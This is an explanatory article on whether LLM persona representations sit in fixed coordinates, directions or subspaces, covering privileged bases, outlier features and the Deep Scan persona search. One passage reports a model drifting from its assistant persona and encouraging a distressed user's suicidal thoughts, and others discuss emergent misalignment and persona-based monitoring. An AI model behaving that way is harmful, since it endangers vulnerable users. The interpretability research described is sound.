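# Whether persona features are confined to specific subspaces within a layer, and how to test for it

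## What would it mean for a persona to have a location inside a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The same model can write as a patient tutor, a utilitarian philosopher or a conservative voter, and researchers call such a character or outlook a persona. The network turns text into long lists of numbers, which differ between personas. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) asked whether each persona has a consistent and unique location among the numbers of a single layer. "Location" can mean at least four things, and a search suited to one can miss the others.

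### Layers, the residual stream and activation vectors

These models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Llama 3 8B, the model on which Cintas and colleagues ran their search within a layer, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The numbers start as the token's entry in a table that covers the whole vocabulary, and each layer then adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

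Each layer makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block then transforms each token's list separately. If h is the list that enters the layer, the two steps, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set them out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, are

h′ = h + Attention(h and the lists of earlier tokens)

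h″ = h′ + Feedforward(h′)

apart from a normalisation that rescales the list before each block. The values of the stream for one token after one layer form an activation vector, and each numbered entry of that vector is a coordinate. A location inside a layer is a place in the space of these vectors, which for Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions.

Coordinates of the residual stream are easy to confuse with neurons. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values inside the feedforward block, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. This makes each neuron a distinct unit in the computation. No function acts so directly on individual coordinates of the residual stream.

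### What counts as a persona

The studies use "persona" for different things. Cintas and colleagues studied fourteen personas: the Big Five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political views. They had the model read statements that a person of each kind would or would not endorse, without asking it to play that person, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each statement. An extravert, for example, would not endorse "I am quiet and don't socialize much". Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead prompted three models to play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the models' answers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind*, use the word more strictly, for a stable profile of dispositions that one can recognise in other contexts. By that definition, a model that plays Charles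 Darwin on request has taken on a role but perhaps not a persona.

A persona's location could mean where the model recognizes the persona in text or where it represents the persona it writes as. A model might recognize that a sentence expresses a conservative opinion without being any more likely to write as a conservative. Measurements taken from statements could show that recognition without showing whether the model is more likely to write that way.

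Whatever material they start from, many researchers summarise a trait with a persona vector, which is the average activation with the trait minus the average activation without it.

### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

Write an activation vector as h = (h₁, h₂, …, h₄₀₉₆). A direction is a vector u of length one, so that u₁² + u₂² + … + u₄₀₉₆² = 1. The reading of h along u is the weighted sum

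u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆.

A single coordinate is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 in one slot and 0 in all the others.

A subspace consists of every weighted sum of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. Projecting h onto a subspace means finding the point in the subspace nearest to h. If U is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection is UUᵀh, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged. For a single direction u, this is (u·h)u.

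If the columns of U are k of the model's own coordinate axes, the projection keeps those k entries of h and sets the rest to zero. A set of k coordinates is therefore a rank-k subspace aligned with the native basis, the axes in which the software stores the activations. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) mention this case in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* as a middle way between single units and directions that combine all units.

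An invented dataset shows how much the choice of axes matters. Suppose activation vectors had only 101 coordinates and two personas, A and B, were equally common. On each of the first 100 coordinates, the average for A is 0.4 higher than the average for B. The 101st coordinate is unrelated to persona. Within each persona, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for each of the first 100 and 20 for the 101st.

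Guessing the persona from any one of the first 100 coordinates, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, would be right only about 58% of the time. A direction u with a weight of 0.1 on each of those coordinates and 0 on the last has length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Along u, the two averages differ by 100 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1² × 1²) = 1. The personas are therefore four standard deviations apart, and a halfway cut-off is right about 98% of the time. Pythagoras' theorem gives the same total separation, √(100 × 0.4²) = 4.

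A rotation changes the axes but preserves all distances and angles. We can choose one that makes u the first new axis and leaves the 101st unchanged. The first coordinate then shows a difference of 4, the next 99 show none, and the 101st is as noisy as before. The persona difference that was spread weakly across a hundred coordinates is now entirely in one.

The number of coordinates a persona occupies depends on the basis, so the count means little unless the model's native basis is special in some way. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that in theory it is not, because rotating the residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reported that in practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary.

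### Principal components and linear representations

Researchers usually first examine such data with principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Each of these principal components accounts for a share of the total variance, and the first k span the rank-k subspace that preserves the most variance. Because PCA doesn't use persona labels, its first component can be unrelated to persona, as the 101st coordinate is in the 101-coordinate example. The result also depends on the assumed geometry, so stretching one coordinate changes the components. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that ranking directions by variance, unlike subtracting one average from another,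 requires a notion of length and angle.

Most of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all features are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B provide a counterexample to the strong version because they represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because showing that it fails for one feature doesn't rule out that it holds for others. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

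The outcome can depend on how researchers define the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers looked for a direction that separates black pieces from white ones and got 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they looked for one that separates "my piece" from "your piece". A persona label such as "conservative" could likewise fail to match the distinction the model represents, and a poor result would then be due to the label. The survey does list the difference between liberal and conservative perspectives among its linear findings, in the middle layers of three models with seven billion parameters each.

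Superposition is the idea that a model can represent more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Polysemanticity means that a single unit responds to several unrelated features, as one would expect under superposition. Cintas and colleagues use the term polysemanticity for coordinates that several personas share.

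### Four hypotheses

With these terms the original question splits into four possible answers.

(a) *A fixed coordinate set* means that the same numbered coordinates carry the persona every time. Cintas and colleagues searched for this kind of location, although they also use the word "subspaces".

(b) The persona is *one direction*, a single weighted mix of many coordinates, like u in the example. A persona vector scaled to length one is an estimate of that direction.

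(c) *A subspace of several directions.* Describing the persona takes more than one weighted mix. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) uses a rank-4 subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The subspace is taken from the contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker saying the same words.

(d) *The persona has no constant location.* Either it shifts with the context, or personas lie on a curved surface, so the direction towards a trait depends on the starting point.

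The first three overlap. A single direction is a subspace of rank 1, and a coordinate set is a subspace that lines up with the native axes. If the persona always moves its coordinates in the same proportions, it also has a direction, with zeros everywhere outside the set. The difference between (a) and (b) is how many native coordinates carry appreciable weight. It is harder to tell (b) from (c) using a persona vector, because subtracting one average from another always yields one vector, however many directions the trait uses.

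The hypotheses come apart when one changes something and looks again.

| Hypothesis | Rotate the axes at random | Draw new examples of the same kind | Change the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinate set | The persona, compact before, spreads over nearly all coordinates | The same coordinate numbers come back | The same coordinate numbers |
| One direction | It is spread out before and after; the separation along it stays the same | The same direction comes back, give or take sampling error | The same direction |
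| Subspace of several directions | Rank and separation stay the same | The same subspace comes back, though the axes inside it may turn | The same subspace, perhaps with a different mix inside it |
| No constant place | The curvature or the shift remains | The same place comes back only if the context is the same | The place, or the meaning of a reading there, changes |

The column on new examples is easy to misread, because an unstable list of coordinates is evidence against a fixed coordinate set but is compatible with a stable direction. Suppose two teams each draw 100 vectors per persona from the 101-coordinate example and list the ten coordinates, out of the first hundred, with the largest differences. All hundred have the same true difference, so sampling noise alone decides which ones make the list, and the two lists will share about one entry (10 × 10 / 100). Yet on those hundred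 coordinates, the two estimated persona vectors will have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

Changing the topic also makes results harder to interpret. If a direction found in statements about taxation fails on statements about schools, the layer may represent the persona in a different direction for the new topic, or the original direction may have largely captured taxation rather than the persona.

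There is some evidence for each form of the fourth hypothesis. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three models and measured distances along the surface on which the points lie. They tested how well distance predicts which of two personas behaves more like a third, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Straight-line distance was right 61–62% of the time, and distance along the surface 66–68%. Curvature accounted for only part of that gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, a flat measure that allows for personas varying more in some directions than in others gave 2.2 of the 6.1 points. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the best direction for pushing a small Llama model towards a behaviour, such as power-seeking, differs between regions of activation space.

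The case for a shift with context comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a direction that separated true from false answers to general questions in a Gemma model, then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. Answers to general science questions kept their positions along the direction. Answers to questions on the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, switched sides, so that the false answer fell on the "true" side. An "ethics" direction also flipped when the prompt announced an "opposite day". Factuality is not a persona, however, and the direction itself stayed fixed while particular answers moved along it. Beckmann and Butlin take the result to mean that the direction tracks what is true for the character the model is currently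 playing. On their reading, the direction has a constant location but was mislabelled as factuality.

### One trait, or all personas together

Reports of a "low-dimensional persona space" describe how much different traits overlap, not how many dimensions a single trait needs. If each of eight traits were exactly one direction, together they could span up to eight dimensions, depending on how much they overlapped. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue* (2026) found heavy overlap, with eight persona vectors having an effective rank of only 1.85 to 3.74, depending on the model. (Effective rank counts how many directions carry comparable variance; it would be 8 if all eight mattered equally.) Whether any of those traits needs more than one direction remains open, since the method gave each trait a single vector.

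The same applies to the larger surveys. Lu and colleagues reduced each role to an average vector, or to two if the model played it both fully and partially, and applied PCA to these vectors. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among roles. Xu and colleagues estimated that their surface has 15 to 23 dimensions. These figures describe how characters differ from one another and don't limit the rank of a single trait such as agreeableness or conservatism. One trait could still have a constant direction even if 2,000 personas form a curved surface.

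Beckmann and Butlin distinguish both of these from a further sense of location, the region of persona space where a character tends to settle. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant sits almost at one end of the first principal component and nearer the middle of the others. This describes the assistant's position within persona space, whereas the four hypotheses concern which coordinates or directions make up that space.

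### Why the answer matters

Monitoring is the most immediate use. Lu and colleagues define an Assistant Axis, the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all roles, and track the model's position along it turn by turn. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and came to encourage suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's position within its normal range, which they call activation capping, mitigated the harm. This kind of monitoring relies on the axis meaning the same thing late in a conversation as at the start. Lampinen and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption for fixed probes in general.

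A monitor can also miss much of the persona signal if it tracks individual coordinates instead of a direction. In the 101-coordinate example, tracking the ten "best" persona coordinates gives a separation of 0.4 × √10, or about 1.3 standard deviations, which is enough to identify the persona 74% of the time. Using the single direction u identifies it 98% of the time.

The gap is wider still for edits. Setting those ten coordinates to zero leaves a separation of 0.4 × √90, about 3.8 out of the original 4, so the persona remains almost intact. Setting all hundred to zero removes the persona, but also everything else the model keeps in those coordinates. Subtracting (u·h)u from each activation vector h removes the whole difference and affects only one dimension out of 101. If personas did occupy small coordinate sets of their own, editing those coordinates would change little else, which is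 why Cintas and colleagues treat heavy overlap between personas as a warning for fine-grained control.

Only experiments can show how narrow an edit is in a real model. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering along the vector for extraversion or agreeableness strongly changed that trait and barely changed the other, though this was a single pair of traits, judged by another language model. Nadaf's edit was less selective. Removing the persona subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning prevented the model from becoming broadly misaligned, but it also abolished the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

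## Do single coordinates of the residual stream carry meaning?

Searching for a persona's own coordinates makes sense only if the model's native axes differ meaningfully from other possible axes. The transformer architecture doesn't require them to differ, but training does favor the native axes slightly. Researchers first noticed this because a few coordinates had enormous values.

### Rotating a trained model

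Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix and multiplying by R changes no distances. Take a trained model and replace every matrix W that reads from the residual stream with WRᵀ. Replace every matrix V that writes to it, including the table of starting values for tokens, with RV. The stream now contains Rh wherever it used to contain h, but each block receives the same input as before, because

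(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh.

If a block computes z internally and writes Vz to the stream, it now writes RVz, and the stream becomes Rh + RVz = R(h + Vz). The stream therefore stays rotated through every layer, until the last reading matrix cancels the rotation as it turns the stream into scores for the next token. Each input still produces the same output as before, although nearly every number in the stream has changed.

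This works only if the normalisation before each block also respects rotation. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)/d).

That quantity depends only on the length of h, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. This step depends on the axes, but one can absorb the scales into the next reading matrix before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction with equal weight on every coordinate. *SliceGPT* (2024) showed how to move the subtraction into neighbouring matrices as well, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model.

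Engineers use the symmetry to compress models. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated trained Llama 2 models to store their activations with fewer bits. The rotation removed the outlier coordinates and left the output unchanged, apart from rounding. This contradicts some later posts, which claim that nobody can rotate a trained model this way because it has come to depend on its native basis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) says more carefully that training breaks the symmetry. A rotated model works just as well, but training would have been unlikely to produce it.

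### Where outlier coordinates come from

Researchers knew about outlier coordinates before they asked what these implied about the basis. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few of them, which changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters, badly disrupted the language model BERT. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked them to how often each token occurs in the training text, and suggested that the very uneven frequencies of words caused them, rather than the architecture.

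In 2023 Elhage and colleagues asked why such large values line up with coordinates. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and counted a coordinate as an outlier if it ever exceeded 6 in absolute value over a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers. Without a preferred basis, a large feature should point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√1280 of its size, or 3%, to each coordinate.

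Because the cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. For the coordinates of one activation vector, with average μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ ÷ (average of (hᵢ − μ)²)².

In an arbitrary basis, the kurtosis should be about 3, the value for a normal distribution. One way to generate a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and scale the result to length one. If every feature has a random direction, an activation vector is a sum of such draws, and sums of normal draws are normal. A kurtosis above 3 therefore implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features' own activations could happen to be normally distributed.

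If 1,279 of 1,280 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, typically changing each by about half a unit, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same contrast in their model, where kurtosis was far above 3 in the native basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

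The researchers then looked for the cause. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike only made the extreme values slightly more common. They also considered rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might be useful to keep large and small features in different coordinates. But randomly rotating the trained model changed its test loss very little, much less than starting training from a different random seed would have.

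They also trained two models with built-in rotations. In the first, all the blocks computed in one set of axes while the stream between them ran in another. The second used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, so transformers don't need a privileged basis to work. In both, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. The heavy tails reappeared inside the first model, in the axes its blocks shared, but the second had only slight traces of them. Large outliers seem to build up only when many layers work in the same axes.

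Ruling out other explanations left the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, as the suspected cause. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 1. SGD moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both equally far. If we now rotate the axes so that one of them points along the gradient, SGD takes the same step as before, but Adam now moves straight along the gradient, so its path depends on the axes in which the software stores the weights.

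In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion by training GPT-2 models with several optimizers. Kurtosis reached 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each weight's update separately, but stayed at about 3 with SGD. The SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, but poorer learning can't explain a similar gap in a model of 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. SGD brought that model to the same loss as Adam in about 16 times as many steps. Adam raised its kurtosis more than 100 above the normal value, while SGD left it unchanged.

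The outliers depend on the architecture as well as on Adam. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) measured outliers with a version of kurtosis that equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In models with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP, which applies Adam in rotated axes that it learns during training, cut this measure from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping Adam but removing the normalisation layers also reduced it. At seven billion parameters, it peaked below 10 without those layers, whereas it exceeded 600 in a standard model. The researchers conclude that the extreme outliers come from the combination of normalisation and per-weight scaling.

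*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) offers a reason why normalisation matters. The root mean square of a vector depends heavily on its largest entry, so a single huge coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others. Outliers may therefore let the model control the scale of the other coordinates.

A different training recipe can avoid these outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, replaced Adam with the Muon optimizer, gave RMSNorm a single scale for all coordinates and added a learned projection to the embeddings. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, was 0.04, compared with more than 1,800 in standard models. Models of the same size and design may therefore differ in how privileged their native basis is.

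Outliers show that coordinates differ statistically, not that they carry meaning. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the most extreme values occur in the same coordinates almost regardless of the input. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and correspond to nothing in the text. A coordinate with a huge value for both conservative and liberal statements isn't evidence of a persona, though it can dominate a PCA.

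### Matching coordinates to meaning

de Varda and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether coordinates carry meaning. They used twelve models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba, the last of which is not a transformer. They asked whether the same axes recur in separately trained systems, and whether individual axes match features that people can interpret.

Their procedure starts with a target, such as one coordinate of another model or a label for whether a sentence is grammatical. They find the single coordinate that correlates best with the target on some of the sentences, then measure the correlation on sentences they held back. Next they rotate the model's activations in small steps until the rotation is completely random, repeating the match at each step. A rotation preserves the distances between the sentences' activations, so a falling correlation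 means the original axes matched the target better than the new ones. Finally, they search for the rotation that gives the best match, to estimate the highest achievable correlation.

If we leave out the noisy 101st coordinate in the 101-coordinate example, the best native coordinate correlates with the persona label at only 0.20. After a random rotation of the remaining 100 coordinates, one of the new axes will usually be close enough to the persona direction u to reach almost 0.5. The best rotation places an axis exactly along u and reaches 0.89. A persona spread this evenly across the coordinates would be harder to find in the native coordinates than in random ones. If its direction were random, native and random axes would do equally well on average.

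In the real models, coordinates matched slightly better in the native basis than after a random rotation, and much better under the best rotation than in either. When de Varda and colleagues matched Pythia-160M with each of the other models on 627 sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Even a correlation of 0.27 means that one coordinate accounts for only about 7% of the variation in its counterpart. But random rotation lowered the score in all twelve comparisons, including one with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. That pair matched better overall, at 0.30, but lost about as much from rotation as the others, so a shared architecture doesn't explain the native basis's advantage.

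The order was the same with brain recordings. Ten people had read the sentences in a scanner, and the researchers matched each small region of the brain's language network to one coordinate. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The native basis came closer to the ceiling here, about a third of the way from random to optimal when all language-responsive regions were included.

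The comparison with interpretable features is the most relevant to personas.

| Feature | Native minus random | Models favouring native axes | Correlation with the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
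| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column comes from a single rotation that the researchers fitted to all the features together. It did as well as a separate rotation for each feature. So the models represent these features well along single directions, most of which are not coordinates. It is less surprising that one rotation works for all of them, since there were only 23 features in spaces of many hundreds of dimensions.

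Outlier coordinates could have produced some of this advantage. A rotation mixes a very noisy coordinate into every new axis, which would lower the scores even if the original coordinates had no special meaning. De Varda and colleagues standardised the coordinates, and left out the first token and any final punctuation because the huge activations on those tokens had inflated the results. These precautions make it unlikely that extreme values explain the whole advantage.

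They also examined how many coordinates are needed to read out a feature. They predicted each feature from all the coordinates at once, after z-scoring, and measured the kurtosis of the resulting weights, which is high if a few coordinates receive most of the weight. In every model, kurtosis was higher in the native basis than after random rotations. This is their closest result to evidence for a fixed coordinate set, but it is a comparison with random axes and doesn't establish that ten or a hundred coordinates would be enough to read out a feature.

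The native basis's advantage grows during training. The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed, at 29 points during training and five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Before training, the average advantage was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and most of the growth came late, after about 60 billion tokens. This fits the earlier evidence that the architecture does little to favour the native axes. A useful test would be to measure the advantage in models trained with Muon, where it should be smaller if Adam is responsible.

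*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine independently trained Pythia models of 70 million parameters by finding the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto another's. These rotations looked completely random. Their average distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries) was within 0.1% of √(2 × 512) = 32, the value expected for random rotations. Coordinate 37 in one model therefore has no special relationship with coordinate 37 in another, which seems at first to contradict the findings above.

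But de Varda and colleagues let a coordinate in one model match any coordinate in the other. If a second model had the same axes in a shuffled order, McCann's distance would still be about 31.97. McCann also found no difference between the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations and those of random ones, which makes it unlikely that the axes were only shuffled. Both tests could miss a weak preference, and the advantage in de Varda and colleagues' Pythia pairs was only 0.009 to 0.017. Either way, a list of persona coordinates from one model is useless for finding the persona in another, even if the two differ only in random seed.

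These results may not fully apply to personas. The largest model had three billion parameters, less than half the size of the Llama 3 8B model that Cintas and colleagues searched. The researchers averaged activations over the tokens of a sentence or word, whereas Cintas and colleagues used the last token of a statement. No feature in the study was a persona, trait or political view. Emotional ratings are perhaps the closest, and the evidence for them was among the weakest. Halfway through the network, where many persona studies measure activations, the native basis was ahead in only seven of twelve models, and its average advantage of 0.019 was not statistically significant.

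### Neurons and other privileged directions

The case for looking at single units is much stronger for the neurons inside the feedforward blocks (often called MLP neurons), because a nonlinear function acts on each one. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) clockwise by 45 degrees first gives (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back can't recover the 1. Because ReLU's effect depends on the choice of axes, rotating these neurons generally changes what the model computes.

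Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a consequence of this in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose two networks solve the same task, and a linear map relates their activations at two neighbouring layers. If the task is hard enough to need every neuron in the first of those layers, the two networks' neurons in that layer must match one to one, apart from their order and scale. This is because each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the network's response where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove the kink or move it to another axis.

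The theorem doesn't cover the residual stream, where no such function acts on the coordinates. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the stream may inherit a weaker version of the effect. Each feedforward neuron writes to the stream through its own weights, which Adam adjusts individually. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may come to respond to the same things. They have not tested this. If they are right, a persona that looks faintly aligned with coordinates in the stream might be easier to find among the neurons that write to it.

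*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) uses "privileged" to describe a set of directions in the residual stream, a sense unrelated to coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues compute one direction for each token in the vocabulary by estimating how a small change to the stream at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. These directions hold concepts that the model can report and reason with. For example, when Claude played a different character, the direction for "fictional" became active.

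Such a finding would still hold under any rotation of the model, because the directions would rotate with it, so it doesn't support a search over coordinates. The directions also don't define a smaller subspace, since the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions and together they may span all of it. The restriction is that only a few are strongly active at once. If personas work similarly, only a few directions might be active at any moment, and which ones are active could change from one sentence to the next.

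### What a coordinate search can find

The evidence justifies searching for personas among single coordinates, but it gives little reason to expect that a few coordinates will capture one. Features lean slightly towards the native axes, so a coordinate that tracks a political view may not be a coincidence. But for every feature that de Varda and colleagues tested, a fitted direction did far better than the best coordinate. A search that can only select coordinates will probably find parts of a direction and may miss much of the rest, as with the ten "best" coordinates in the 101-coordinate example.

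Searching many coordinates for the best match can make a single coordinate look more meaningful than it is. With 400 statements and no real effect, the best of 4,096 independent coordinates would still correlate with the persona label at about 0.19 by chance. The same search can be run on an equal number of randomly rotated axes. If it finds equally strong correlations there, it has found nothing special about the original coordinates.

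## Do particular personas have their own coordinates?

Cintas and colleagues searched directly for coordinates specific to particular personas and found large sets that distinguish a persona's statements from others. They used the overlaps between these sets to judge how distinct the personas are. But large sets overlap substantially by chance, and a single direction spread over many coordinates would also produce sets like these.

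### The statements and the layer

The fourteen datasets come from a 2023 collection by Perez and colleagues. A language model generated the statements, and a model also labeled each one as matching the persona or not, with a confidence score. Cintas and colleagues kept personas that had at least 300 matching and 300 non-matching statements with a confidence of 0.85 or more, and used 600 statements per persona.

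A non-matching statement doesn't necessarily express the opposite persona. For example, "Women should be subservient to men" is a non-matching statement for a liberal, but nothing similar appears among the conservative statements.

The researchers recorded each statement's last-token activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They searched mainly in the last layer because PCA showed that matching and non-matching statements were furthest apart there.

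### How Deep Scan works

The persona study's search method, Deep Scan, detects unusual inputs to a neural network. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, used it to pick out AI-generated images among real ones. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, adapted it to language models and tested it on true and false statements about cities. The persona study refers readers to these papers for details of the method.

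The method starts with reference inputs that set the expected values. When the aim is to find a persona's coordinates, these are the non-matching statements. For every coordinate of every test statement, the method then calculates an empirical p-value, which is low if few reference statements have such a high value:

p = (1 + number of reference values at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of reference statements)

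If four of 99 reference statements have a value at least as high, p is 5/100, or 0.05. For a coordinate unrelated to the persona, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% should be 0.05 or lower.

Next comes a score. A group of sentences and a group of coordinates together contain N p-values, one for each pairing. Suppose N_α of them fall below a threshold α, where chance would give about αN. Rateike and colleagues used a score called Higher Criticism, which divides the difference by the standard deviation expected under chance:

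score = |N_α − αN| ÷ √(Nα(1 − α))

Ten sentences and 100 coordinates give 1,000 p-values, of which about 50 should fall below 0.05 by chance. If 120 do, the score is 70/√47.5, or about 10. Rateike and colleagues tried ten thresholds between 0.05 and 0.5 and kept the highest score.

There are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible groups of coordinates, too many to try, so Deep Scan starts with a random group of sentences and a random group of coordinates. It first keeps the coordinates fixed, ranks the sentences by their share of p-values below the threshold, and scores the top one, the top two, and so on. One of these groups is guaranteed to be the best for that threshold. It then fixes those sentences and ranks the coordinates in the same way, which takes only 4,096 comparisons per threshold. It repeats the two steps until the score stops rising. At that point, changing only the sentences or only the coordinates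 can't improve the score, but changing both together might, so the search restarts several times from different random groups.

These p-values are low only when a coordinate is unusually high. Rateike and colleagues noticed that false statements raised some coordinates and lowered others, so they combined searches in both directions. The persona study describes p-values only for unusually high values. A search that used only those p-values would miss any coordinate that a persona consistently lowers, however large the change.

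### How well the search identifies a persona

Cintas and colleagues searched at three levels. At the narrowest, they compared a persona's matching statements with its own non-matching ones. At the next, they compared its matching statements with those of the other personas in the same topic, such as conservative statements with liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ-rights ones. At the broadest, they compared all the matching statements in one topic with those in the other two.

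The search returns a group of sentences along with the coordinates, so the researchers could check whether it had picked the right sentences. Precision is the share of the picked sentences that belong to the persona, and recall is the share of the persona's sentences that the search picked. The table gives averages over 100 runs with 200 test statements each.

| Persona | Precision / recall against its own non-matching statements | Precision / recall against other personas in its topic |
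|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.47 / 0.78 |
| Liberal | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.90 |
| Anti-immigration | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.98 |
| Anti-LGBTQ-rights | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.57 / 0.86 |
| Neuroticism | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| Agreeableness | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.71 |
| Openness | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.47 / 0.84 |
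| Cultural relativism | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.95 |
| Moral nihilism | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.79 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.50 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.89 |
| Deontology | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.66 |

Whole topics were easy to tell apart, with precision between 0.89 and 1.00 and recall between 0.84 and 0.95. Single personas were much harder to distinguish from others in the same topic. Only anti-immigration, anti-LGBTQ rights, neuroticism and moral nihilism had both high precision and high recall. For nine of the other ten, precision was between 0.42 and 0.63. If half the test statements came from the persona being tested, many of these results are about as good as guessing.

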